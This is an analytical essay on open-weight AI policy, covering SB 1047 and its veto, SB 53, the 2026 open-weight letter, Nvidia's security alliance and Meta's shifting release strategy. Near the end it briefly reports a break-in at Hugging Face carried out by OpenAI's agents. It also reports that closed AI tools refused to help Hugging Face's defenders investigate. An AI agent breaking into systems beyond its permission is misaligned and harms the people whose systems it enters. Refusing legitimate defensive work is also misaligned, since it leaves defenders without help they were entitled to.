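The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could vouch for a model after so much fine-tuning. OpenAI had found that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. But a much lower limit on fine-tuning would have shifted responsibility to hobbyists and small companies, which open-source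 groups would have disliked even more. Opponents who wanted to spare both the original developer and the fine-tuner had to say who would be responsible instead.

### Opposition from the Alliance and Mozilla

The AI Alliance criticised SB 1047 in May 2024 and repeated its concerns in a short statement while Newsom was deciding whether to sign. It argued that the bill put undue burdens on open-source development, which would discourage innovation, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people rely more on proprietary systems. It thought a veto would allow "a more balanced approach".

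The Alliance did not mention in this statement that Wiener had amended the bill since May, narrowing the shutdown rule and sparing most people who fine-tuned open models. It also did not identify the duties it considered too heavy or propose changes to them. It wrote on behalf of its members but named none of them.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which was also a member of the Alliance, sent a more specific letter on 8 August, a week before the final amendments. They supported the bill's goals and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly and to reconsider whether developers could identify tests that would show a model, and especially its derivatives, to be safe. They also wanted a wider definition of open-source AI that included models released with some legal or technical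 restrictions.

Wiener met some of these requests. He replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. The final bill no longer defined open-source AI, but it kept the duty to consider altered copies.

The letter was less convincing on the compute threshold. Mozilla and its partners expected start-ups, researchers and universities to exceed it soon, but they did not discuss the cost condition, which would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on the computing. The state agency had no power to lower that amount.

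Mozilla still objected after the legislature passed the bill. In an update on 30 August, it asked Newsom to consider the "serious harms" the bill might do to open source, though the update did not explicitly ask for a veto. Mozilla had described itself and its partners as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". The Alliance also supported "thoughtful" regulation, but its statement offered Wiener nothing he could use to revise the bill.

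House Science Committee Democrats published a letter opposing SB 1047 that cited the Joint Statement in a footnote, although the statement had named no bill. The letter also cited research disputing that abilities appear suddenly in larger models. The Alliance's later statement does not refer to the Joint Statement. Mozilla objected to SB 1047, but signing the Joint Statement does not show that the other signatories opposed the bill.

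### How Wiener and his supporters answered

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that would write into law commitments the largest companies had already accepted voluntarily. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Hinton thought it took "a very sensible approach" and wanted legislation "with real teeth".

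When critics charged that the bill would create ruinous liability, Wiener replied that people could already sue AI developers. He told Lawfare that he supported open source, and accused some people at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz of falsely telling developers that they could go to prison. Earlier versions of the bill did mention perjury. But as Brookings explained, a California court can convict someone of perjury only for a statement they knew was false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been enough.

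According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the letter from House Democrats, the letter also wrongly claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist yet. The federal government had published guidance in July, and the bill's final text required developers only to consider it.

OpenAI also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that the company suggested businesses would leave California and argued that Congress should regulate AI to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument", since the bill would also have applied to companies elsewhere that served Californians. His answer on Congress was weaker. Congress could set a national rule, though it showed little sign of doing so.

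Some opponents made more careful claims about the bill's effect on open models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* admitted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier, which it said would also hurt safety research. Start-ups feared that companies such as Meta would close their models to avoid liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

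A developer could have published a model above the threshold if its tests showed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The predicted end of open releases near the frontier would therefore have come only if models at that level became dangerous, or if developers were too unsure of the law to risk publishing. Nobody could rule out the second possibility in advance, because no court had decided what reasonable care means for publishing a model's weights.

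### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified. He gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, he argued, and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do.

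Newsom's complaint about settings is the argument for regulating applications, which IBM and Ng had been making since 2023. But he never mentioned open source or open weights, the main subject of both Mozilla's letter and the Alliance's call for a veto. Many others, including the groups in the R Street Institute's letter, had also made the argument for regulating applications to him, so the overlap is poor evidence that either coalition influenced him.

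He then asked Li, one of the bill's leading critics, to lead a group of experts that would propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Her appointment suggests that he was listening to the bill's opponents, but she had stated her objections publicly and under her own name.

Newsom's reasons also support different conclusions. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state needs a law that covers more developers, including the start-ups that SB 1047 deliberately spared. His remark about basic functions is accurate, since a covered model would have had to pass the same tests even if people used it only to summarise menus. However, the developer would have tested the model as a whole, and the restaurants would have had no duties.

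Newsom's worry about relying on size was sounder. The Assembly committee had admitted that a model trained with a tenth of the threshold might one day be capable of critical harm. To address this, Wiener would have let the state adjust the threshold from 2027, but not the cost condition. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

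### The Alliance's advice in 2025

Li's group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft report in March 2025 and invited comments. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* recommended applying existing laws where possible instead of adding to rules that were already "complex and fragmented". The Alliance called the actual risk from downstream use the "biggest unknown" and illustrated this with its example of the menu and the patient. It wanted each participant, from the developer to the user, to handle the risks it understood best, so that developers would not have to "micromanage" what others did with their models.

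The principle of dividing responsibility along the chain can support quite different laws. Surman had also wanted to divide it, but he wanted to make sure that the leading laboratories bore their share, while the Alliance stressed the limits of what a developer can control.

The Alliance also urged the experts to treat open-source AI as a way to address wider social concerns, and noted that the EU's AI Act has exemptions for open models. When the group asked where scientists were struggling to agree, the Alliance listed five families of specialised open models, for tasks such as writing code, discovering materials and observing the Earth. These are good examples of what open models can contribute, but they don't answer the question and have little to do with the most capable general models.

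Elsewhere in its comments, the Alliance wrote that there was "no doubt" that open-weight models performed competitively with closed ones. If so, open models may also match closed ones in dangerous abilities, a possibility the Alliance did not discuss.

The AI Alliance (2025) made a similar case in New York on 10 June 2025, when it wrote to the leaders of the state legislature to oppose the RAISE Act, a bill on the most capable models. In its summary of the letter, it objected that the bill made developers liable for uses they could not control and relied on counts of operations, which it considered outdated.

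### What SB 53 requires of open-weight developers

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It regulates models rather than uses. Like SB 1047, it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has no condition on training cost. Newsom was therefore now willing to accept a law based on model size, provided that it relied mainly on disclosure.

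SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that sells access. Every covered developer must publish basic information with a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

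Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. These duties would apply to Meta if it published a model above the threshold, but not to a small non-profit laboratory.

The law omits the parts of SB 1047 that most worried open developers. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it doesn't forbid them to release one that poses an unreasonable risk. It requires no independent audits and creates no new liability for harm a model causes. The framework must cover how developers protect "unreleased" weights, wording that allows them to release weights.

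The revenue limit spares small companies, but it can also spare developers of very capable models. Z.ai's revenue in 2025, for example, was about a fifth of the limit. Even if its models exceed the compute threshold and California can enforce the law against a Chinese company, Z.ai would not have had to publish a safety framework or a summary of catastrophic risks when it released GLM-5.3.

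## Did the companies' positions follow their commercial interests?

The companies that argued over open models in 2023 mostly took positions that suited their business, and several changed their conduct when their business changed. Each side accused the other of seeking rules for its own profit.

### The accusations of 2023

Chris Padilla of IBM directed his charge of regulatory capture at Microsoft in particular. He told O'Brien that raising fears about open source had been "the Microsoft model for decades", because Microsoft had always opposed open programs that could compete with Windows or Office. Yann LeCun made much the same accusation against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic when he complained of "massive corporate lobbying".

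Some history supported Padilla. In 2001 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called the free operating system Linux a cancer. In May 2023 the company proposed that the US government license highly capable AI models and the data centres that run them. But Microsoft had changed a good deal since 2001. It bought GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source code, in 2018, and in July 2023 it was Meta's preferred partner for distributing Llama 2. IBM was not a neutral observer either, since it had backed Linux from the 1990s while competing with Microsoft.

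According to O'Brien, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in April 2023 that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". He also worried that, in the longer term, some systems would be too dangerous to publish, and gave the example of an AI that had learned to set up its own biological laboratory.

The matching charge against Meta and IBM was that they promoted openness because they were behind. Neither had a closed model that could compete with GPT-4, so they would lose little by giving models away and would gain if customers stopped paying OpenAI. Meta acknowledged a large gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 in its paper on the model. IBM only began selling its watsonx AI service in July 2023. When it launched the AI Alliance that December, its Granite language models were available only through that service, and it began publishing their weights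 the following May.

Meta was giving AI away before ChatGPT appeared, so being behind its competitors can't fully explain its behaviour. It had published PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, years earlier. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, it offered researchers the weights of OPT, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.

### How a company gains by giving a model away

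Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea in a 2002 essay to explain why large companies pay people to write free software: they want the complements of their own products to be as cheap as possible. One of his examples was IBM, which was becoming a consulting business and stood to gain because customers who spend less on software have more to spend on consultants.

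The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose an AI system costs a hospital $1 million a year, and ten hospitals can afford it. The developer of a closed model receives $400,000 of each hospital's payment, suppliers of chips and cloud computing receive $350,000, and consultants receive $250,000. If a free model does the job equally well, the price falls to $600,000, and perhaps 20 hospitals can afford it. The suppliers' income then doubles from $3.5 million to $7 million and the consultants' from $2.5 million to $5 million, while the closed developer's falls from $4 million to nothing.

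Nvidia and the cloud companies benefit as suppliers, and IBM benefits as a consultant. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it benefits mainly as a user of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in April 2023 that because outside developers used PyTorch, Meta could easily build their improvements into its products.

Zuckerberg gave further reasons in an essay in July 2024. He complained that Apple had tightly controlled what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue as publishing a model would for a closed developer.

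He argued that no single release gave away much of an advantage, because the competition was close. That is true for a company in the middle of the field, but a company with the best model, or one it hopes to charge for, gives up much more by publishing the weights. If commercial interest drives these decisions, we would expect companies to publish weights when they are behind or make their money elsewhere, and to withhold them when they have a model worth selling.

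### Was Llama really open?

The word "open" also has commercial value. It earns a company goodwill among programmers and, under the EU's AI Act, can exempt it from some paperwork. Lazzaro reported that by December 2023 critics were complaining that the word had become a marketing term.

Llama 2 was their main example. Meta called it open source, but its licence required the largest companies to ask permission, banned certain uses, and forbade anyone to use the model's output to improve other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. Its head, Stefano Maffulli, wrote in July 2023 that the licence did not meet this definition, because an open-source licence can't exclude particular users or purposes. He and LeCun both signed the Joint Statement three months later.

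Researchers also criticised Meta for not disclosing Llama 2's training data. Meta had listed the datasets in its paper on the first LLaMA, but in the Llama 2 paper it said little more than that the data came from public sources and not from its own products. Andreas Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University scored chat models on 13 aspects of openness, from training data to documentation, and placed Llama 2 near the bottom of their online table.

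Llama 2 did better that October in a transparency index led by Stanford researchers, ranking first among ten models with 54 points out of 100, against 48 for GPT-4. The results are compatible because most of the models in the Radboud table came from groups that published far more than Meta did, while the Stanford index included several closed models. Meta was more open than its large competitors but less open than small non-profit groups such as EleutherAI.

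David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader criticism in their August 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. They accepted that open models can be more transparent and that others can reuse and extend them, but denied that this would make AI democratic, because building a leading model takes data, labour and computing power that a few companies control. They also argued that those companies profit from openness. When outsiders build on free tools such as Meta's PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, the company can absorb their work cheaply and influence the standards everyone uses. A company can also cite its openness when asking for exemption from regulation.

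West worked at the AI Now Institute, whose leader, Amba Kak, signed the Joint Statement about two months later. Kak's signature is therefore no evidence that she accepted Meta's use of the word.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish data that it can't legally share, an exception some open-source advocates thought too lenient. EleutherAI's Pythia met the definition, but Llama 2 and the models from Microsoft and Mistral that the Initiative examined did not.

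Meta replied that it agreed with the Initiative on many things but not on this. It said there was no single definition of open-source AI, because earlier definitions did not cover the complexity of modern models. The reply is partly persuasive about training data, since even committed advocates disagreed about how much a developer should have to publish. But it doesn't answer Maffulli's objection to the licence, because the same restrictions would stop an ordinary program from counting as open source.

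### The open-weight letter of July 2026

Most of these companies had to take a position again in the summer of 2026. Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter on 24 July asking American policymakers to support open weights and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. The letter followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, many of them Chinese, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). A White House official had also said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers.

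The signatories argued that American leadership in AI depended on a wide range of open models rather than a single frontier model. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique but objected to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

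They repeated much of the Joint Statement's case on safety but conceded more. They accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The appeal to national leadership was new, since the Joint Statement does not mention any country's lead in AI.

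Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the letter's original signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which had supported the 2023 coalitions, as well as Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Dell. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft shepherded the letter, while Fortune (2026) described the group as led by both Nvidia and Microsoft. The signatories praised open weights for creating rivalry "across cloud chips, applications, and services". Several of them sell those things, so they would also gain from the public benefit they described.

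OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the original list of signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, explained their absence commercially, arguing that these companies led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Later signatures complicated this explanation. OpenAI had signed by the next day, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted it among 32 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

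If OpenAI and Google stood to gain from a crackdown, they signed against that interest. But signing required little of them, since the letter commits nobody to publishing a model, and a company can oppose "premature" restrictions while supporting later ones. Both companies had also published some smaller models, and Google sells cloud computing to people who run other developers' models. OpenAI also had reasons to worry about Chinese competition. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models.

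Three days after the letter, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. This position suits a company that sells only closed models and whose model Moonshot was accused of copying. It is also broadly what one might expect from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, if he believed his own warnings about misuse. Anthropic's business and its position have both been fairly constant since 2023, so it is hard to tell whether commercial interest or belief explains the position.

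Meta's support for distillation is a change from 2023, when Llama 2's licence forbade using the model's output to improve competing models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so signing the letter required no further change in policy.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance that IBM and Meta founded. The new alliance's stated purpose is to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

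Nvidia's main example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month. Closed AI tools had refused to help Hugging Face investigate because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance launched with more than 35 founding partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Palantir but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. Meta, which had signed the letter three days earlier, is not on Nvidia's list either. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, and Amazon joined that day, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

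Some of the alliance's work could help companies whatever chips they use. A working group drafted guidelines for collecting confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and publishing the lessons, and the Linux Foundation opened the guidelines for public comment. Other contributions are closely tied to Nvidia's products. Cisco's tool for controlling AI agents runs on Nvidia's OpenShell software, and the security company CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

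These tools are free, but companies that run open models on their own machines need chips, and Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else. In March it recruited eight AI companies, including Mistral, to develop open models on its cloud service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*. Nvidia also wrote that the world needs "both closed and open models", a position that suits its business because it supplies the developers of both.

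### Meta closes its models, then opens one

Meta is the best test of whether commercial interests explain the companies' positions, because it changed direction twice. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the company would be careful about what it published, and in 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Meta had hired Alexandr Wang under a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI, and had offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that investors wanted evidence that such spending would pay off.

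Closed models did not give Meta the lead. Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one coding leaderboard, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg explained the decision in a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open-source AI, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

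He wanted American open models to be the best in the world. He wrote that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones faced more restrictions on training data, and he asked the US government to reduce those restrictions. But he opposed blocking access to foreign open models, and did not think a block would work. Meta's shares rose almost 2% before the market opened, after falling about 10% since the start of the year, according to International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026).

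Meta published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. A licence that is free only for some would fail the Open Source Initiative's test, as Llama 2's did. This time, though, Meta more accurately called the model "open-weight" in its announcement, rather than open source.

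Meta's decisions fit its commercial interests well. It published model weights when it trailed its competitors and had no AI service to protect, closed its models when it was spending heavily to catch up, and opened one again while it was still behind. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, but by 2026 the company was offering developers access to Muse Spark through its own service.

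Safety may also have been a reason to close the models, and Zuckerberg had mentioned it in 2025. But models became more dangerous over the following year, so safety alone would not explain why Meta then opened one. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met its own release thresholds. The rise of Chinese open models is a better alternative explanation, since someone who cared only about American influence might also have opened the model. Meta's commercial interest favored the same decision, so the timing doesn't show which motive was behind it.

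### Which other companies moved?

| Company | In 2023 | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published Llama 2; co-founded the AI Alliance | Signed the letter; promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 after a closed launch |
| IBM | Co-founded the AI Alliance; sold access to its Granite models | Signed the letter; joined Nvidia's alliance; published Granite weights |
| Microsoft | Asked for licences; distributed both OpenAI's models and Llama 2 | Helped lead the letter; joined Nvidia's alliance |
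| Nvidia | Sold chips to both sides; stayed out of the AI Alliance | Helped lead the letter; launched its own alliance |
| OpenAI | Asked for licences; kept its leading models closed | Signed the letter; had published gpt-oss, but kept its best models closed |
| Mistral | Published its first model's weights | Signed the letter; joined Nvidia's alliance |

Microsoft's change is striking, given Padilla's accusation. In 2023 its AI business depended heavily on OpenAI, which bought computing from Microsoft. OpenAI has since spread its orders among several suppliers, and Microsoft has more to gain from cloud customers who run other developers' models. But Microsoft still owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, so it stood to lose if open models took OpenAI's customers. Microsoft's two positions are also partly compatible, because a government could license a few of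 the most capable models without banning open weights.

OpenAI shifted toward open models after a competitor released one. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. It kept stronger models to sell, so it gave away relatively little, as one would expect if it was following its commercial interests.

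Mistral changed sooner. In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, it launched its best model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and began selling it through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also invested in the company. Mistral's earlier warnings about the Act may still have been sincere, but the launch showed that its business did not require every model to be open. In July 2024 the company published the weights of Mistral Large 2, but only for research and non-commercial use.

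IBM's case is less informative because the company earned money from consulting and business software in both years and supported open models in both. It would have supported them whether it believed in openness or merely profited from it. Nvidia's business also gave it reasons to favour open models in 2023, but it took a leading public role only later. This may be because some of the largest closed developers now train partly on chips designed by Google or Amazon, which makes a wider range of customers more valuable to Nvidia.

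Overall, commercial interest better explains which models a company publishes than which letters it signs. A company that publishes a valuable model gives up potential sales, while one that signs a letter gives up almost nothing. The 2026 letter had more than 270 signatories, including rivals with different businesses, so it is poor evidence of what any one of them would give up for openness.

### Supporters with little to gain

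Commercial interest poorly explains why many people signed the Joint Statement. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji study the harm AI systems do, and they had no model to sell. The campaigners against housing discrimination who signed the 2024 letter from Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology to the Commerce Department had none either. Lazzaro thought the range of members in IBM and Meta's AI Alliance gave it "some sense of balance", but she also asked whether the group would benefit established companies.

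Academics do have a professional interest in open models, because some of their research requires access to the weights. Universities may also welcome a company's money or computing. But these interests give academics no particular reason to favour Meta's licence or IBM's consulting business. A researcher who wants access to models might be just as happy with a law that forced closed developers to provide it.

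Mozilla's position is harder to explain by commercial interest. It had started a company to build open AI in March 2023, so it had a stake in the outcome. However, it got most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Google was on the closed side in 2023, so Mozilla had a financial reason to stay quiet. Mark Surman also asked for binding rules on open developers, which is difficult to explain as an attempt to help Mozilla's own projects avoid regulation.

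The other side also had supporters without an obvious financial stake. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he warned about extinction. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that had long criticised Meta's social media business, told O'Brien that releasing such models without guardrails was "completely irresponsible". David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, praised open source in other technologies but thought AI was different. Since there were such people on both sides, the dispute can't have been only about money.

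### What a motive can't settle

A company's interest affects how much anyone should learn from its opinion. The effect can be written as a formula:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the company makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance the company makes it if it is false).

If Nvidia would call open models good for security 95% of the time whether or not they were, its opinion shouldn't change a listener's odds that the claim is true, because the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1. If an independent expert would say the same thing 60% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false, that opinion should triple the odds. Nvidia's motive makes its opinion less useful as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Padilla and LeCun therefore had a reason to check closed developers' claims about danger, and Meta's critics had a reason to check Meta's claims about safety.

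Evidence that others can check does not depend on the motives of whoever presents it. Hugging Face used an open model after closed ones refused to help, and any chip sales Nvidia gains as a result don't change that fact. Whether it justifies Nvidia's policy is a separate question. Closed developers could meet part of the objection by giving verified security teams models that refuse less often, but a team may not have time to apply during an attack.
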